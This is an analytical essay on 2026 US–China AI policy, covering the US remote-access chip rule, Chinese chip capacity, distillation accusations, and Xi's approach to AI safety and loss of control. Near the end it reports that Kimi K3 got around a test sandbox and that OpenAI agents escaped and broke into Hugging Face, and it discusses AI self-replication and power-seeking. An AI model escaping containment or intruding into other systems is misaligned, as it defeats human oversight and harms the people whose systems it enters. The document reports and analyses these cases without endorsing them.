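A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them, for example by renting time on them in Malaysia and training its model over the internet. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop this. BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule itself, which refers more directly to stopping firms from "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips.

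The rule regulates the supply of chips, not remote access itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide, and a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese because of its parent.

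"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and added up across all the chips. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. A small firm can still rent a few dozen chips, but a company training a leading model needs far more. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between them.

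The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

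China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November by accusing Washington of abusing export controls and departing from the consensus between the two presidents. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry spoke of "long-arm jurisdiction" the same day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Xi was milder when he met Trump in Shenzhen two days later, saying that disagreements the two sides could not settle at once "should be managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating", according to the Chinese readout quoted by China Money Network.

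Minerals are Beijing's best means of retaliation. China refines almost all the world's gallium, which goes into specialised chips, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials that have both civilian and military uses. Beijing suspended that ban for a year in November 2025. On 24 November 2026, a week after threatening countermeasures, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension, but only to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to the US military stayed in force throughout, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) noted.

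Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry think tank, told Global Times that the extension showed goodwill. The extension is also short. The wider trade truce runs to 10 January, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), so the ban could return within weeks if talks fail. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, by contrast, told China Money Network that she thinks Beijing is showing restraint because it badly needs to stop further controls and regards Trump personally as its best hope of doing so.

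### What China can make

The rapid growth in China's chip output is weak evidence of progress in AI, because the official figure includes every kind of chip, even the cheap ones in washing machines and cars.

Sales of domestic AI chips have risen sharply. Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expected Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon to dominate chip sales for AI servers. Hart (2026) reported in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* that revenue at Biren, another chipmaker, rose by nearly 2,000% in the first half of the year, though only from about $9 million to $183.9 million.

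Market share can be misleading here. Suppose Chinese firms want 100 units of compute, domestic makers can supply 45, and another 40 would come from abroad if Beijing allowed it. Blocking the imports raises the domestic share from 53% to 100% but cuts the available compute from 85 units to 45. Domestic makers can also outsell Nvidia more easily while customs officers are stopping its best permitted chip at the border.

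The quality of Huawei's chips is harder to establish. Hart cites estimates that the Ascend 910C runs language models at 60–70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Its peak speed in the low-precision arithmetic that suits inference is about a seventh of that of Nvidia's newer B300. Huawei compensates by joining more chips together. At these speeds, a customer needs about one and a half 910Cs to replace an H100 and about seven to replace a B300, plus the electricity to run them and better links between them.

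Replacing each Nvidia chip with several Chinese ones also strains chip manufacturing, where China is weakest. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that, at its September 2026 conference, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that the chip goes on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best.

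### Models and distillation

China trails the United States by much less in models than in chips. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and they lead among models whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the largest open model to date by number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

US officials attribute this to distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to imitate them. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and chip controls do little to prevent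 it. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view is more plausible, because a company that trains on another model's answers still has to design its own model and make it run efficiently on scarce chips. But to the extent the accusation is true, it weakens China's claim to self-reliance, because companies that learn from American models depend on American companies staying ahead and keeping their models accessible.

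### Do the controls hold China back?

US export controls have deprived China of a good deal of compute, and prices and orders show that its firms are short of good chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, AsiaOne reported. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

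Beijing caused some of that scarcity itself, though, because Chinese officials would not let in H200s that Washington had licensed. The effect of US controls is clearer with chipmaking tools, which Beijing wants but cannot buy. Huawei is short of chips at least partly as a result.

The effect of the controls on Chinese models is less certain. China's AI computing capacity has kept growing fast, and its models' lag of some months behind American ones is not crippling. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be with unlimited Nvidia chips. If they would match the American ones, the controls have caused the whole lag. The remote-access rule could widen the gap, but it is too new to have done so.

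### Do they speed up self-reliance?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Huawei a market. This is partly true, but Xi's aim is older than the controls. According to a later account in People's Daily Online, he was already calling for breakthroughs in core technologies as soon as possible in August 2020. The buyers' position changed in 2022. A company like Tencent had little reason to choose a slower Chinese chip and rewrite its software until it could no longer count on getting the faster foreign one. Its orders then brought Chinese chipmakers revenue, and its engineers found faults in their products.

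Beijing itself now protects Huawei's market, so relaxing US controls has not brought Nvidia back. After Washington relaxed them for the H200, Jensen Huang still told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. The argument that America should sell chips to keep China dependent is therefore much weaker, although the $35 billion order suggests that many firms would willingly depend on American chips if Beijing let them.

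The US export controls have probably reduced China's compute now and strengthened its chip industry for later. Which effect matters more depends mostly on the time frame. The lost compute matters most if the next two or three years of AI are decisive, but over ten years, a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers would matter more.

### The cost of refusing chips

The 600,000 H200 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong give a rough measure of the computing power Beijing is giving up. Each chip does about one quadrillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, so together they amount to some 600 EFLOPS. If the official national total of 2,592 EFLOPS uses the same precision, the idle chips equal about 23% of China's total AI computing capacity. The chips alone would draw about 420 megawatts at full load, before cooling, and Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong lacks the power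 to run them.

Chinese AI companies bear most of this burden, through more expensive servers and slower training. It also affects their customers, because the AI Plus programme is pushing factories, clinics and offices to use more AI while the government restricts the supply of chips to run it.

Beijing has reasons to accept this. Washington stopped H20 sales with little warning and could do the same with the H200, leaving firms with software built for chips they can no longer buy. Every large H200 order would also take business from Huawei when it needs customers. Officials seem to have looked for a compromise. In July, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne, they told companies they could get limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference. This directs the foreign chips to training, where they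 are hardest to replace, and gives Huawei the larger and steadier business of running models. The compromise depends on Huawei making enough chips, which the company says it cannot yet do.

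## Speed and safety: how Xi's policy weighs AI development against risk

Beijing turns away foreign chips on security grounds, to avoid depending on suppliers that could cut China off. Xi uses the same Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), which means both "security" and "safety", for protection against AI that harms people or escapes their control. It is therefore often hard to tell which danger he means.

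### What Xi has said about risk

At the Politburo study session of April 2025, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities but also "unprecedented risks and challenges", in CSET's translation of the readout. He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, technical rules and ethical codes. He also wanted systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

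Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, noted in DigiChina's forum on the session that Chinese leaders had not called AI risks "unprecedented" before. They added that documents at this level usually contain only a sentence or two on safety, not a whole paragraph. But the goal of "safe, reliable and controllable" AI dates from the 2018 session, and earlier government documents had described similar emergency systems. Xi did not name the risks, so he could have meant chatbots that spread rumours, criminals who use AI for hacking, or machines that nobody can switch off.

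Xi was more specific in his keynote to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and to stay "always under human control". He asked governments to take seriously both AI's inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and its secondary risks, which come from its effects on society. He said China would make sure that the "fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability".

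In the Chinese text the steed is a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day. At the end of the speech, Xi said that the more AI advances "a thousand *li* a day", the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control (失控), in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Much of the keynote repeated earlier language. The demand for human control goes back at least to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal Xi made in October 2023, and the list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeats one from April 2025. The reference to loss of control is more notable. It does not appear in the April readout, though readouts omit a lot. China's internet regulator had adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle in September 2025, according to The Straits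 Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xi used the regulator's language in front of foreign guests ten months later.

Right after the passage on human control, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to countries that place their own security above that of others. He named no country, but this is Beijing's standard complaint about US chip controls. He therefore presented runaway AI and US export policy as parts of the same security problem.

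### Development and security together

The official doctrine is to coordinate development and security (统筹发展和安全). In the keynote, Xi said China gives the two equal weight. The official English version omits the equal weighting, stating only that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

Xi has long described security as the precondition of development, and development as the guarantee of security. On this view, falling behind in AI is itself a security failure, because a country that does so may be unable to defend its networks or may have to rely on a rival's models. American advocates of a slowdown usually treat speed as the source of the danger, but Xi's doctrine treats slowness as dangerous too and leaves officials to judge which is worse in a given case.

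That judgment is difficult because "security" covers many concerns, and loss of control over AI is only one of them. Political security, meaning the Party's hold on power, comes first in Xi's general theory of national security, and for AI it means controlling what chatbots tell people. Other concerns include social instability caused by fake videos, rumours and lost jobs; the misuse of AI for fraud and cyberattacks; and dependence on foreign chips and software. Chinese officials also worry about attacks using foreign models. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, The Straits Times reported.

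A measure that reduces one of these dangers may not affect another, or may make it worse. Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, which lets customers at home and abroad run them without an American supplier. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and anyone can remove its safeguards. By praising open models, officials are therefore putting self-reliance and influence ahead of preventing misuse, at least for now.

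### What developers must do

China has no general AI law, so developers' binding duties come from narrower rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to use lawful training data and uphold "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. The Cybersecurity Law gained an article on AI in January 2026, but it mostly sets tasks for the state, such as monitoring risks.

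A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks the assessment was designed to catch, starting with subversion, separatism and other political offences, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Reviewers then put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

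This test takes companies time and money, but it is poorly suited to the dangers Xi described in July. A model may fail 100 questions in 1,000 and still pass. That failure rate is tolerable for rude or biased answers, but even one working recipe for a biological weapon would be unacceptable. The questions also test what a chatbot writes, whereas loss of control depends on what an AI system does when it has tools and a goal, for example whether it copies itself to another computer. And the 2023 rules exempt models that a company uses only in-house, where a powerful new model spends its first weeks or months.

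In a September 2024 framework, Chinese regulators wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources by itself, replicates and seeks power. The 2025 version added a scenario in which AI does this after a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions to the user.

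None of this requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The Straits Times describes no such requirement in its survey of the Chinese rules. It reports that the standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, but does not say that they must. Regulators may privately ask more of the leading companies, but China probably has no general testing requirement.

The gap matters because Chinese models are now capable enough to cause this sort of trouble. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a sandbox, a sealed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. In a more serious case that July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to investigate the intrusion. Eastmoney's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reported that Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said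 in November that a Chinese model had helped to handle an international incident, probably this one.

### The slow progress of the AI law

The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In the 2025 plan it replaced the draft with a general promise to work on AI legislation.

The promises have become firmer in 2026. In March, Justice Minister He Rong said the government would speed up research on AI legislation. On 31 July the NDRC referred to an "AI Law" by name and promised to speed it up, according to Sina's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that on 3 November Wang announced faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" law, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin gave no date for a draft.

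凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reported that Wang also promised companies transition periods under the new rules and "regulatory sandboxes", in which they can test products under looser rules. In return, developers and operators should disclose security risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If the law makes disclosure compulsory and defines incidents broadly enough to include a model escaping its test environment, it would do more to address loss of control than the content tests do. If the definition is vague, companies will decide for themselves what to report.

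### The *Qiushi* essay

The starkest Chinese warning of 2026 came from an essay signed Qing Yuan, not from Xi. *Qiushi* published the essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, on global AI governance, on 16 November. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website ran the passage again on 27 November.

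Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* warns of human extinction and an intelligence explosion, neither of which Xi mentioned in his July keynote. Readers could easily attribute these warnings to Xi because the essay quotes the keynote at length and borrows other sentences from it without quotation marks. Editors at *Qiushi* would hardly print a warning that they expected Xi to reject, so the essay is decent evidence of what the Party now considers acceptable to say, but much weaker evidence of what Xi believes.

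*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But an expert commentary on the CAC's website explaining the 2025 framework had already linked loss of control to human survival.

Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the essay's warnings. Qing Yuan wants red lines that AI must not cross, better detection tools and room for industry to experiment, but does not call for a slowdown. The great powers distrust each other, which Qing Yuan blames on unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan therefore recommends that the powers start by cooperating on uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This might build trust, but it postpones cooperation on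 the danger the essay presents as most alarming.

### What Xi and Trump agreed

Xi and President Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The firmest result on AI came in September, when both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials could use such a channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The Chinese account reported by 凤凰网 also included a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

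The two sides differed even over the name of the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects" his choice and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

In November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) by BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, and is less reliable than Trump's own words. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans "always" involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve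 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the Chinese readout, contains neither point. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he does not report an agreement to do so. The readout mentions "super intelligence" only in a list of fields in which Trump wanted more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

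Beijing has published this kind of commitment before. When Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their accounts. Beijing's silence about the military understanding in 2026 suggests that Chinese officials did not consider it a formal agreement or had not settled its wording.

Bessent gave two versions of the agreement. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." An air-defence system that shoots down a drone by itself would break the first rule but not the second. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The summit did not bring the two leaders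 closer on international rules either. On the day they met, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

### Is Xi racing to AGI?

Americans who oppose slowing AI development often argue that China would not slow down in turn. The argument depends partly on whether Xi is trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

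Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and he read Xi's call for home-grown chips and software as a direct response. "For Xi and the Politburo, game on for AI supremacy," he concluded. Supremacy need not mean AGI, but other evidence suggests that Chinese companies are pursuing it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Chinese firms are more set on AGI than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name it as their goal, and jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

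Xi has not given a few top laboratories as much compute as possible, as soon as possible, as he would be expected to do in a short race to AGI. Beijing left some 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in Hong Kong and encouraged local governments to subsidise AI for small manufacturers. Triolo's emphasis on self-reliance has held up well, but it fits a contest over decades better than a short race. The companies' ambitions are real, but they are better evidence of what Xi's government permits than of what it is directing.

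Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in the same forum that China thinks it can win through adoption "instead of a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence". Helen Toner of CSET observed that the April 2025 readout did not mention AGI or even large language models. Xi did not mention AGI in the July 2026 keynote either. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries, and that China's leaders do not judge every advance by whether AGI is near. If so, we would expect China to adopt policies that spread AI widely and measure success by adoption. AI Plus was already such a policy when Loke wrote, and the State Council gave it adoption targets four months later.

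But China can pursue both broad use of AI and AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge through robots and feedback from the physical world. If they are right, putting AI into thousands of factories is also a route to AGI, whether or not Xi intends it. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thinks that Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI as long as it is useful and has basic safeguards. The Five-Year Plan's call to explore general AI fits her account better than the claim that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

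The remaining view is that Xi's concern about risk is real but comes second to growth and rivalry. Nobody in the forum stated it exactly that way, but two contributions support it. Scott Singer of Carnegie called Xi's April 2025 remarks his most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date, but noted that safety advocates were still a minority in Chinese technology policy. Wagner and Zhou judged that the speech amplified China's existing safety policy without redirecting it, and doubted that it would speed up rulemaking.

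Singer also expected regulatory action soon. He was right about guidance, since the CAC expanded its framework within five months and the guidelines on agents followed in May 2026. Wagner and Zhou's doubts have proved more accurate on binding law, which China was still promising nineteen months after the session. Rivalry has also shaped the debate. When Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, China's state-run Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

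Of the three accounts, broad adoption best explains where Xi's government has put its effort, and the priority given to growth and rivalry best explains why its safety rules lag behind its warnings. The second judgment would look wrong if regulators held back a leading Chinese model because of its capabilities. It would look stronger if the AI law included long transition periods and no test for dangerous capabilities.
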